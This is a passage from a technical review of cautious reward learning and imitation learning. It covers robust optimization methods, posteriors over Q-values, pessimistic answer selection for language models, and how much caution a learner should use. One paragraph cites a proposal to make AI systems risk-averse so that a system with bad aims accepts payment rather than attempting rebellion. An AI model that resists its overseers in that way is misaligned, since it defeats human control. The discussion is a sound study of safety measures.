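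Bayesian REX is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of posterior as PG-BROIL and differs mainly in the objective. In TrashBot, adding some caution raised the number of pieces of trash collected from 1.6 to 8.4, which is surprising because caution normally lowers average performance.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* explains that the demonstrations left it unclear whether the person valued collecting trash or just being in the white area. The mean reward function gave the two features about equal weight, so a robot could earn a high reward by staying in the white area. PG-BROIL also had to do reasonably well under some hypotheses that gave the white area a negative weight, and it could only do so by collecting trash.

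But collecting trash in the white area also increases the mean reward, so the best policy for Bayesian REX's own objective should collect plenty of it. With equal weights, a robot that stays in the white area for all 100 steps earns 100 units, and eight pieces of trash add only 8. A policy-gradient method can easily miss such a small improvement, especially in a short training run. Caution may have helped mainly by making the trash a larger part of the training signal. Training Bayesian REX for longer, or comparing both policies' scores under the posterior mean, would show whether this is right.

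There are other reasons to discount the size of the gap. The TrashBot result uses λ = 0.8, the best of the values tried, and a test on fresh runs would avoid that selection. In a second table for the same task, PG-BROIL picks up 9.2 pieces but spends 2.0 steps in the gray area instead of 0.1. The posterior sample had only 20 reward functions, so "the worst 5%" was a single function, and the objective put 80% of its weight on the mean and 20% on the worst case. Still, the difference between 1.6 and 8.4 is several times the standard deviation of either result, so selection alone is unlikely to explain it.

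Reacher is a better test of caution about reward uncertainty because the demonstrations contain no information about the unknown region, whose weight in the posterior ranged from −1 to +1. PG-BROIL spent far less time in that region than Bayesian REX and no less time at the target. Part of the 13.5 steps Bayesian REX spent in the region may be due to sampling error, because its mean weight for the region was positive, while a symmetric prior and no evidence should give a mean of about zero.

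Whether avoiding the region was right depends on what it contained. In a related experiment with a known prior, the same arm had an 80% chance of a bonus in such a region. The table counts steps there against a learner, which favors the cautious learner by definition. Boxing doesn't have this weakness, because the game score measures what the learner was supposed to achieve, but there too the reported λ of 0.3 was the best of those tried.

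### Why RAIL did badly

Santara and colleagues designed risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) after finding that policies trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) often had more runs with very high costs than the experts they imitated. Like GAIL, RAIL trains a classifier to tell the learner's actions from the expert's and uses its output as a cost. RAIL also adds a term to the objective for the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average total cost of the worst runs. The original experiments used the worst 10%. In five simulated control tasks, including walking and reaching, RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL.

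In TrashBot, RAIL collected 1.1 pieces against PG-BROIL's 8.4. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* attributes RAIL's poor result to its guarding against chance outcomes under one learned reward function, whereas PG-BROIL guards against having the wrong reward function. The methods do differ in this way, but this experiment can't isolate the effect of that difference.

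TrashBot's movements are deterministic. Randomness comes from where new trash appears and from the policy's random choices, so RAIL had little outcome risk to reduce.

The methods also had different information. PG-BROIL used all six demonstrations, the three judgements and the three features that define the task. RAIL had only the better demonstration from each pair and had to build its cost function from the raw states and actions. GAIL, which is RAIL without the CVaR term, had the same limited information and collected only 2.2 pieces, or 3.3 with 82 times as much training. So most of the gap between RAIL's 1.1 and PG-BROIL's 8.4 would remain if RAIL weren't cautious. A fair test would compare the two kinds of caution using the same demonstrations, features and reward posterior, in a task with both random outcomes and an ambiguous reward.

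### A posterior over Q-values

Bayesian REX needs someone to compare runs. For ordinary demonstrations, the likelihood still depends on Q-values. QVIRL, the 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues, avoids repeated planning by inferring the Q-values first and deriving the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state. This direction takes one step, whereas going from rewards to Q-values means solving the whole problem.

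A neural network produces a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and an embedding that determines how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. The correlations are essential because demonstrations can't determine the offset of the Q-values, so each Q-value can be very uncertain even when the differences between them are fairly certain. Training balances the fit to the demonstrations against the distance from the prior. It approximates every distribution by a Gaussian, including the distribution of the maximum in the formula, which isn't Gaussian.

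Two other methods serve as comparisons. ValueWalk also works with Q-values but uses MCMC, so it is accurate but slow. AVRIL is fast. It estimates a distribution over rewards but only a single set of Q-values, with a penalty that keeps the two consistent. These Q-values imply a single best policy, so AVRIL leaves out reward functions that imply a different one, and its posterior is too narrow.

AVRIL is also very sensitive to the strength of that penalty. In a 3×3 grid, it returned essentially the prior at a strength of 0.1. At 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where an accurate posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64. At 0.5, its standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. In the 100 larger grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals for the reward were well calibrated and AVRIL's weren't. Intervals for the expert's action probabilities showed the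 same pattern, containing the true value 91% of the time for QVIRL and 73% for AVRIL.

A small example shows how a learner can use this posterior to be cautious. In a grid with one cell of unknown reward, a demonstration is consistent with the cell being worth crossing or worth avoiding. Crossing has a mean Q-value of 8.0 and going around has one of 5.2, so a risk-neutral learner crosses. A learner that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean values crossing at 2.7 and goes around.

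In the 100 grids, planning for CVaR instead of the mean made a large difference under the true reward only with AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues derived each policy from its own method's posterior, but they also scored the policies under ValueWalk's posterior, which shows whether caution improved the tail. Scores use the earlier scale, where a random policy earns 0 and the best policy 100 under the true reward, and the errors are standard errors.

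| Policy | Mean return under the reference posterior | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, for the mean | 112.1 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, for CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, for the mean | 106.4 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, for CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, for the mean | 5.4 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, for CVaR | 27.1 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 64.0 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |

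Optimizing CVaR improved the tail by 2.2 points with ValueWalk and 0.7 with QVIRL, both within the reported errors. ValueWalk's small gain is notable because some improvement was almost guaranteed when the same posterior was used to choose and score the policy. QVIRL's smaller gain came with a loss of nearly 17 points in mean return. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less well than the mean, in which case its cautious policy was optimized against the wrong hypotheses.

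AVRIL's cautious policy scored 100 points higher in the tail than its risk-neutral policy, but only because the risk-neutral policy was so bad. The cautious policy was still far behind QVIRL's risk-neutral one, which is another reason to improve the posterior before making the policy cautious.

The last row shows that these tail scores can be far from a policy's true performance. The best policy for the true reward has a tail score of −4.1, because the demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 cells and the best policy often goes through the others. The scores are also too high for the learned policies. ValueWalk's policy for the mean should earn 112 according to the posterior, but it earned 75 under the true reward. This may be partly because the prior treated a cell's reward as unrelated to whether the run ends there. The program that generated the grids actually ended the run at the highest-reward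 cells, so an agent couldn't collect those rewards repeatedly.

QVIRL can learn from raw images. With 20 demonstrations, it averaged 19.7 points in the Atari game Pong, against 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that has no posterior. In Space Invaders, it scored 701 against IQ-Learn's 740. These results show that the posterior scales to images, but they don't show whether caution helps there, because the comparison of mean and CVaR policies covers only the grids.

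### Pessimism in language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A simple way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N answers to the same question and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. As N grows, the reward model is more likely to have overestimated the returned answer's reward.

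Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, proposed ranking answers by the lower end of a confidence interval for the reward. They trained a reward model on 42,306 comparisons by 1,500 people from 75 countries. As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of features from a pre-trained network. The method also estimates each person's reliability from traits such as age and experience with language models, so in effect β varies from person to person. The lower end of the interval is the lowest reward the answer gets from any weights in a region around the estimated weights. Ranking by it is therefore worst-case caution about the reward function, limited to weights in that region.

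In the test, a language model wrote up to 128 answers to each of 805 questions, and a separate, stronger reward model scored the selected answers. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of both rules with penalties, including a Wasserstein penalty for departing from the language model's usual answers.

| Answers to choose from | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound | Highest estimate, with penalty | Highest lower bound, with penalty |
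|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

If we count two more kinds of penalty, the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons share the same questions and answers and the published table has no error bars. Without a penalty, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%.

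It also did little about the problem it was meant to solve. Between 40 and 128 answers, the score fell by about 50 points with either rule, which suggests that both increasingly picked overestimated answers. The penalty, which uses no estimate of uncertainty, had a much larger effect. It raised the score by 22% to 53%, and the score then fell by only 16 to 18 points over the same range.

The effect may be small partly because the intervals were too similar. The paper gives two example confidence intervals for the difference between two answers' rewards, and both extend about 1.16 on either side of the estimate. If the uncertainty is nearly the same for every answer, subtracting it hardly changes the ranking.

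This may be partly because the method bounds each answer's total reward, while comparisons only provide information about differences in reward between answers. The total includes uncertainty that all answers to a question share. Bounding an answer's advantage over a reference answer would cancel this shared uncertainty, as baseline regret does for policies.

The intervals also cover only errors in estimating the weights. In one of the two examples, someone asks for a Bloody Mary recipe. The reward model rates a recipe for a different drink, with tequila instead of vodka, significantly above an answer that gives a rough version of the right recipe but then drifts into unrelated messages. Neither answer is good, and an interval that assumes the features are adequate can't show that the ranking is doubtful.

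### Cautious about chance, optimistic about the reward

A method can be risk-averse about outcomes but risk-seeking about the reward. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner whose objective is a high CVaR over runs. After each of K runs, someone compares the run with a fixed reference run, and an adversary may reverse up to C of these judgements.

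False judgements do more damage when the objective is CVaR, because for the worst share α it can multiply the importance of a run by up to 1/α. Ni and Lai's method therefore gives less weight to comparisons in areas where it knows little, since a single false judgement could mislead it most there. They prove that the total loss compared with the best policy grows at most in proportion to

(d/κ)·√(K/α) + d·C/(κα)

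up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features, and κ measures how sensitive the judgements are to differences in reward. For the worst 20% of runs, the penalty for false judgements is five times as large as for the mean, while the ordinary cost of learning is only about 2.2 times as large.

The learner then plans for the reward function in a confidence region under which it can achieve the highest CVaR. This optimism is a standard way to explore, because acting on a hypothesis that is too favourable soon reveals the error. In simulations with two-step runs and 20 false judgements out of 6,000, the method lost about half as much as a version that weighted all comparisons equally.

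Such a learner is "robust" to false judgements and "risk-sensitive" about outcomes, but it isn't cautious about what people want. If it didn't know whether the penalty for driving on the verge was 0 or 20, it would assume 0 and try it. That can be reasonable in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm and every run gives feedback, but it is a poor rule for a system whose first mistake could do serious harm.

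In terms of the three places for a risk measure, the newer methods compare as follows.

| Method | Demonstrator model | Chance outcomes | Reward uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX | compares finished runs | mean | weighted sum of mean and CVaR |
| QVIRL with a CVaR policy | mean | mean | CVaR |
| Liu and colleagues | compares finished answers | none | worst case in a confidence region |
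| Ni and Lai | compares finished runs | CVaR | best case in a confidence region |

### Judging a run or judging a decision

Three of these methods learn from comparisons of finished runs or answers, which could avoid the problem with risk-averse demonstrators. The outcome of a finished run is already known, so someone who judges it by its total reward doesn't have to weigh any risk.

In the verge example, the verge's true cost is 15, and the learner's prior is uniform between 0 and 30. Suppose a person watches one recording of a car using the verge and another of a car taking the detour, which costs 12, and prefers the detour. With β = 1, this single judgement puts 96% of the learner's posterior above 12. The learner correctly infers that the verge probably costs more than the detour, without knowing how the person feels about collisions that might have happened.

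People sometimes judge a run by the driver's decision rather than by its outcome. Suppose the second recording shows a car that stays in its lane as the truck approaches, and nothing happens. That run costs 0, so it has the better outcome. A person who averages the worst fifth of outcomes may still call it reckless, because by that measure staying in the lane has a cost of 20 and the verge only 15. If the learner treats this as a judgement about outcomes, its posterior mean for the verge's cost falls to 1.2, even lower than the estimate of 2 from the learner that wrongly assumed a risk-neutral driver. Instructions to the people comparing runs should therefore specify whether to judge the outcome or the driver's decision, and the learner's likelihood has to match those instructions.

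## Setting the level of caution, and deciding who sets it

In BROIL, the weight λ on mean performance and the tail share for CVaR control how cautious the learner is. Brown and colleagues leave both settings to the user and give only general guidance on choosing them.

### Treating λ as a price

λ is easier to choose as a price than as a bare number. The learner gives up mean return as long as each extra unit of CVaR costs no more than (1 − λ)/λ units of mean. That limit is 0.11 at λ = 0.9, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 9 at λ = 0.1.

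A designer can compute the best policy for many values of λ, plot each policy's mean return against its CVaR, and look for the point where small gains in CVaR start to require large losses in mean return. For the furniture robot, with CVaR of return taken over the worst half of hypotheses, the steps are as follows.

| Change in policy | Mean return lost | CVaR gained | Price per unit of CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
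| from always scrubbing to half the time | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| from half the time to a quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| from a quarter of the time to never | 1 | −1 | – |

After the first step, each unit of safety requires giving up twice as much expected return, so scrubbing half the time is the natural candidate, and any λ between 1/2 and 2/3 selects it. The designer still has to decide whether a unit of safety is worth giving up 0.5 units of expected return. The last step worsens both expected return and safety, so no value of λ selects it.

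If the robot is cautious about baseline regret instead, its mean advantage over the person and its CVaR both change in proportion to the amount of scrubbing, so the trade-off curve between them is a straight line. The robot then jumps from never scrubbing to always scrubbing as λ passes 2/3. A designer who wants something in between can set a floor on CVaR and maximize the mean subject to it, which adds one constraint to the linear program. With a floor of −2, the robot scrubs a quarter of the time. A floor is also easier to explain to a customer. A floor of −2 means that, averaged over the worst half of hypotheses, the robot does at most 2 worse than the person would have done.

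### Choosing the tail share

The tail share determines how much an unlikely hypothesis can influence the policy. If the posterior gives a 2% probability to the hypothesis that scrubbing ruins an heirloom, that hypothesis makes up a tenth of the worst 20%, two fifths of the worst 5% and all of the worst 2%. A designer can therefore set the tail share by deciding how unlikely a misreading can be and still matter, then check that the sample contains enough reward functions in a tail of that size.

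A smaller tail share doesn't always push behaviour further in the same direction. At λ = 0, the furniture robot scrubs a quarter of the time if it considers the worst half of hypotheses, but a third of the time if it considers only the worst quarter, which is a single hypothesis. When it scrubs a quarter of the time, its lowest return comes from the hypothesis under which dusting earns nothing, so protecting against that hypothesis means scrubbing more.

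### Checking the choice on a new sample

The designer picks a point on the curve after seeing it, so the choice may depend on chance variation in the posterior sample. Suppose the furniture robot draws 100 reward functions, and the hypothesis under which scrubbing does damage turns up 20 times instead of the expected 25, while hypothesis 1 turns up 30 times. The robot then switches to constant scrubbing at λ = 0.52 instead of 0.67. A designer who had chosen 0.6 would get a robot that always scrubs instead of one that scrubs half the time. The damaging hypothesis turns up 20 times or fewer in about 15% of samples of 100.

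With 2,000 independent draws, the typical error in a hypothesis's share is about one percentage point. An error of that size moves the switch by only about 0.03, which is too little to change the choice of 0.6. The designer can check this by running the sampler again from a different starting point, recomputing the curve, and seeing whether the same λ still gives much the same policy. If it doesn't, the designer can draw more samples or move λ away from the switch. This check catches only simulation error, because two samples from the same wrong demonstrator model will give similar results.

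### A vacuum robot and a car

A car facing an unknown object doesn't always need a lower λ than a vacuum robot facing an unfamiliar floor pattern, although the contrast Brown and colleagues draw between the two suggests it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that hitting the object carries a penalty of 10,000, and slowing down carries a penalty of 5. Driving on has an expected penalty of 100, so even a risk-neutral car slows down. For the vacuum robot, suppose there is a 1% chance that cleaning carries a penalty of 20 for damage, and skipping the patch carries a penalty of 1. Cleaning has an expected penalty of 0.2, so a risk-neutral robot cleans. If the robot considered only the worst 5% of hypotheses, cleaning would have an average penalty of 4, and the robot would leave the patch dirty. Here λ = 1 is right for both machines because their reward functions already account for the stakes.

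In practice, the sampled hypotheses may not include any in which collisions matter far more than travel time. Brown and colleagues scale every sampled list of weights to length 1. With two features and a uniform prior over such lists, the probability that collisions matter at least 1,000 times as much as travel time is below 0.1%. Lowering λ gives the few extreme hypotheses more influence, but a prior that reflects how bad collisions are would address the cause by making those hypotheses less rare.

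### What demonstrations reveal about caution

BROIL requires a setting for how much risk of misreading the demonstrator is acceptable. This is different from the demonstrator's own tolerance for outcome risk, so that tolerance is not necessarily the right value to use.

People express their tolerance for outcome risk whenever they choose between a safe option and a gamble. A learner can try to infer this preference from their choices, though it is hard to separate from how bad they consider the possible outcomes. The learner can't infer from demonstrations how much risk of misreading the demonstrator's preferences is acceptable, because demonstrators know what they want and don't face that risk when they act. The driver who swerves onto the verge knows how bad the verge is, so the same swerve is compatible with any λ.

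One argument for using the driver's attitude anyway is that handing a task to a learner is a gamble for the person, since the learner may have misunderstood. Someone who judges other gambles by the worst fifth of outcomes might judge this one the same way. But this is a guess, because people can treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, as Ellsberg's urns show, and the probability of a misreading comes from a posterior that the person has never seen. Better evidence would come from choices about the risk of misreading, such as whether the person will answer ten more questions before letting the robot start.

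### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) asks whether someone who chooses for another person may use any rational attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to the other person's. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) asks this question about AI agents and compares two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk, and the user may choose among several tools.

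The case for proxies is strongest if people care about the risks themselves as well as the results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet that pays off. The client has lost nothing if they care only about money, but if they also mind having their savings put at risk, the adviser has done something that goes against what the client values, despite the profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues also think that an agent writing emails or arranging meetings in someone's name should act as that person would.

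Their model for tools is the menu of retirement portfolios that an employer offers. In one example, $10,000 invested in the conservative portfolio in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. The same amount in the aggressive portfolio would have grown to about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Customers can compare these figures without knowing decision theory, and the menu leaves out extremes such as holding only stocks. There are also intermediate designs, including an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is reckless.

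A proxy needs a reliable measure of its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues are sceptical of the usual method, asking people to choose between hypothetical lotteries. Different versions of these tests even rank different people as the most risk-averse. In experiments by Holt and Laury, people were more cautious when the money was real, and they underestimated how much they would avoid risk at high stakes.

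Simple self-reports do better. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 people in Germany and found that asking people how willing they are to take risks gives a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. A single factor explained about 60% of the variation in their answers about areas such as driving, health and money. Much still depends on the area, so a user who drives carefully may invest boldly.

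Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, assigning them to one of five classes, and adjusting the agent within each area as it observes what they do. A travel agent in software might get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. They conclude that tools with preset attitudes have considerable advantages over proxies, though they haven't tested the proposal. (OpenAI, which sells such agents, funded the work.)

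The evidence supports coarse categories over finely fitted lottery parameters. This evidence is less of a problem for learning from demonstrations, because Clatterbuck and colleagues consider real behaviour a more valid guide than hypothetical choices. But the airport example is ambiguous in the same way as the detour around a collision risk. A traveller may arrive six hours early because they dislike risk in general, or because missing this flight would mean missing a wedding.

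All of this evidence concerns outcome risk. A company that used the answer on the 0-to-10 scale to set λ would be treating a willingness to take risks in driving or investing as a willingness to be misunderstood. A menu could still work for λ if its labels described misreadings, for example by showing what the robot would do at each setting if it had the wrong idea about scrubbing.

Developers may also set an AI's risk attitude for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A system with bad aims might then accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. This is also aversion to outcome risk, and it wouldn't make the system more careful about misreading its user.

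### One decision or many

Even a perfectly measured risk attitude may be the wrong one to copy. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whether an artificial agent acts for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many agents at once, and calls this the moral proxy problem.

In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre must choose which of two accidents to send its only team to. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue and doesn't consider that irrational or immoral. But a designer who sets the rule for 100 independent cases is choosing between saving 100 people for certain and saving 150 on average. The riskier rule has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

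In another case, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it moves over. A driver might reasonably stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill 300 people on average and moving over would kill 200.

An agent that acts for its user should sometimes be risk-averse, while one that acts for a designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each decision. Thoma finds serious problems either way. People reasonably disagree about risk, which is a reason to let users decide for themselves, and it seems unfair to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of self-driving cars. But designers do decide for thousands of cars, and letting each car be cautious in its own way almost certainly leads to more deaths overall.

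The argument depends on having enough repetitions. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would refuse a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but would be more willing to accept 100 such flips. The average gain is $125 per flip (not $250, as they state), and someone who takes all 100 still has about a 7% chance of losing money overall.

Thoma's argument also depends on independence, which is why it doesn't carry over to the risk that a robot misreads what people want. Thoma assumes known probabilities and independent cases, so the argument is about outcome risk. Suppose a robot's action gains 10 if the robot has understood what people want and loses 30 if it hasn't, with a 10% chance of misreading. If 100 robots each misread their users independently, the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 100,000. If all 100 use the same learned reward function, there is a 10%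 chance that they lose 3,000 in total. The average gain is 600 in both cases, but with a shared reward function the losses don't average out. Robots that learn separately from their own users fall somewhere in between, because they may share a mistaken demonstrator model.

A manufacturer could therefore have good reason to make its cars risk-neutral about traffic and still be cautious about the reward function they share.

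### When the person's attitude is unknown

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) proposes that when we choose for someone else, we should use their own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.

In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, which may be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat relieves a spasm but causes intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice does nothing for a spasm, leaving moderate pain, but reduces the pain of a pulled muscle to mild. Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance, even if you would risk heat on your own shoulder, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

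Suppose relief is worth 12, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. If the two injuries are equally likely, heat has the higher mean, 6 against 5. Buchak represents risk avoidance by giving less weight to benefits that occur only in some cases, for example by squaring their probability. Heat is then worth 0.25 × 12 = 3. Ice guarantees 4 and has a 50% chance of 2 more, so it is worth 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.5. With squared probabilities, heat is the better choice only if the chance of a spasm exceeds 60%. For someone who goes by the mean, the threshold is 43%.

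Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also complain about missing a good chance. A client whose adviser is too timid loses possible gains, and treating those as less important than losses already assumes risk aversion. They say that Buchak doesn't justify this asymmetry, but her 2017 paper does, on the grounds that whoever makes a choice owes a stronger explanation to someone it leaves badly off than to someone it leaves fairly well off. Someone who rejects the asymmetry may reject this premise too. The objection has some force for an agent whose mistakes mostly lose its user money or time, and in that case asking the user is better than either default.

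Buchak's rule covers unknown attitudes to outcome risk, and she explicitly declines to extend it to unknown desires. If you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and don't know whether they prefer chocolate or vanilla, neither flavor is the cautious default, so you may as well pick arbitrarily or go with what most people like. A learner's reward uncertainty is uncertainty about desires, so the rule as it stands does not support a low λ.

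The ice cream example is easy because neither mistake matters much. Suppose the choice is between a flavour that everyone finds acceptable and one that half of people love and half hate. Buying the second exposes your acquaintance to a risk, even though the risk exists only because you don't know their taste. Buchak's reason for caution, that worse results need more justification, seems to apply here as well. If it does, a learner should be somewhat cautious about misreading people by default. It shouldn't plan only for the worst hypothesis, because Buchak holds that missed benefits need justifying too.

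People can waive such a default for themselves. The owner of a vacuum robot can reasonably accept a higher λ in return for cleaner floors, but the owner of a car can't accept, on behalf of pedestrians, a greater risk of misreading. For machines that can hurt bystanders, it makes sense for a regulator or designer to set a minimum level of caution about the reward and let users choose any setting at or above it.

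## Wrong conclusions about safety, and how to test for them

Several common arguments that a learner is safe confuse the demonstrator's attitude to chance with the learner's caution about the reward. Small examples show where these arguments fail.

### "We modelled the person as risk-averse, so the learner is cautious"

Suppose the driver accepts a 15-minute detour to avoid a 10% chance of a collision, and the learner's prior for the harm of a collision, measured in minutes of detour, is uniform between 0 and 200. If the learner models the driver as risk-neutral, the harm must be between 150 and 200, with a mean of 175. If it models the driver as averaging the worst fifth of outcomes, the harm can be anywhere between 30 and 200, with a mean of 115.

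The learner then plans its own trip on the same roads by minimizing expected cost. With the risk-neutral model of the driver, the short road has an expected cost of 17.5 minutes, so the learner takes the detour. With the risk-averse model, the expected cost is 11.5 minutes, so the learner takes the short road and accepts the risk that the driver avoided.

This happens because a risk-averse driver takes the same precaution against a smaller harm than a risk-neutral driver would. The learner attributes part of the precaution to the driver's risk aversion, which it doesn't share. Its inference may be correct, but it needs another source of caution. It takes the detour again if it averages the worst fifth of outcomes when planning, which gives the short road a score of 57.5, or the worst fifth of hypotheses, which gives it a score of 18.3.

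To test the claim, a designer can give the learner the true reward function and then switch demonstrator models. The learner's behavior should not change, because it no longer has to infer the reward. When the learner goes back to using its posterior over reward functions, switching models can make it bolder, as here, or more timid, as in the verge example.

### "The learner is cautious, so the demonstrator model hardly matters"

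In the verge example, the true cost is 15 for the verge and 12 for the detour, so a policy that uses the verge loses 3. The table gives the bound on that loss at several quantiles of the reward posterior.

| Quantile | Risk-neutral demonstrator model | Risk-averse demonstrator model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 3 |
| 95% | 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 0 | 7.8 |

The risk-neutral posterior contains no cost above 4, so its bound is 0 at every quantile. Brown and Niekum state that the bound assumes a demonstrator who may make mistakes but is trying to maximize total return, which this driver is not trying to do.

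A learner that ignored the swerve would have done better. Its prior mean for the verge is 15, so it would have taken the detour.

As a simple precaution, the designer can compute the bound under several demonstrator models and report the largest, or mix the models. Suppose the risk-averse model starts with a probability of only 10%. The swerve had probability 67% under that model and 13% under the risk-neutral model, so one swerve raises the risk-averse model's probability to 36%. The bound at the 95% quantile of the mixed posterior is then 5.2, which is above the true loss. In this example, giving the risk-averse model a small initial probability protects the learner better than any amount of caution under the risk-neutral model alone.

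### Counting the same aversion twice

A person who judges gambles by the average of their worst fifth of outcomes faces a 10% chance of losing 30. To this person, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 15, so they pay 10 to avoid it. The learner's inputs include the payment and the probability but not the size of the loss, for which it has a uniform prior between 0 and 120.

With a risk-neutral model, the learner infers that the loss is above 100, with a mean of 110. If the designer then makes the learner copy the person's risk aversion, the learner scores the gamble at 0.5 × 110 = 55. When the only alternative is a loss of 30, the learner refuses the gamble. The person would have accepted it, since they score it at 15, which is less than 30.

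The person's aversion has inflated both the inferred loss and the weight on it, and each effect can multiply the mean loss by as much as 5. If the learner knew that the person would pay at most 15, and its prior had no upper limit, it would infer a loss of 150 and score the gamble at 75, which is 25 times the true mean loss of 3.

A single payment doesn't isolate the error, because even the right model still allows losses between 20 and 120 and scores the gamble at 35. Suppose the person also refuses to pay 16. The risk-averse model now allows only losses between 20 and 32, while the risk-neutral model still allows losses between 100 and 120. The next table gives each learner's scores for the original gamble and a new one with a 50% chance of the same loss.

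| Demonstrator model | Learner's planning | 10% chance of the loss | 50% chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk-neutral | mean | 11 | 55 |
| risk-neutral | worst fifth | 55 | 110 |
| risk-averse | mean | 2.6 | 13 |
| risk-averse | worst fifth | 13 | 26 |
| the person's own score | | 15 | 30 |

The learner in the first row comes close to the person's score for the original gamble because it overestimates the loss but doesn't share the person's aversion, and these two errors nearly cancel. At 50% they no longer cancel, so a designer who tests only at the original probability could approve a learner with a badly wrong reward. Changing the probability while keeping the loss fixed reveals the problem.

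Double counting makes the learner more careful, but it can still harm the person the learner acts for. A learner that refuses a gamble must choose something else, and here the person pays 30 to avoid what they consider a loss of 15.

### "More demonstrations will fix it"

More data corrects a posterior only if the demonstrator model is close enough to the truth. Suppose the driver in the verge example follows a softmax rule with β = 1 and scores each option by its worst fifth of outcomes, where lower is better. Staying in the lane scores 20 and swerving onto the verge scores 15, so the driver swerves 99.3% of the time. Two learners know β but assume different attitudes to risk. Both see the driver swerve in the first decision, and after 1,000 decisions they have seen the driver stay in the lane 7 times, about the expected number.

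| | After 1 decision | After 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of the verge, risk-neutral model | 2.4 | below 0.1 |
| Bound on the loss (95% quantile), risk-neutral model | 0 | 0 |
| Mean cost of the verge, risk-averse model | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| Bound on the loss (95% quantile), risk-averse model | 7.5 | 3.6 |

The risk-averse model arrives at the true cost of 15, and its bound approaches the true loss of 3. The risk-neutral model moves away from the true values because it can fit such reliable swerving only by setting the verge's cost near zero. Even a cost of zero would produce swerves only 98.2% of the time. Its posterior still narrows as the data accumulate, which a designer could mistake for successful learning.

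More data of the same kind reveals the poor fit only slowly. The risk-neutral model predicts at least 18 stays in 1,000 decisions instead of 7, but 100 swerves in a row would not be surprising under that model. A single choice between certain outcomes is much more informative. When offered the verge or the detour, this driver takes the detour 95% of the time, but after 1,000 decisions the learner with the risk-neutral model gives the detour a probability of less than one in 100,000.

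### What the theory of misspecification proves

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in a demonstrator model a learner can tolerate. Their learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, as if it had unlimited data, so the errors they find are errors that more demonstrations can't remove. Let f be the rule by which the learner assumes that a reward function produces behaviour, and g the demonstrator's real rule. If the true reward function is R*, the learner settles on some R_h that satisfies

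f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if R_h is always close enough to R*. (The full definition adds technical conditions, such as that the demonstrator never behaves in a way that f makes impossible.)

For the softmax model, they obtain exact conditions for success in the original environment:

- R_h always ranks all policies correctly only if the demonstrator also follows the softmax model, though β may be wrong.
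- R_h always has the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator's most likely action in every state is the one with the highest expected return.

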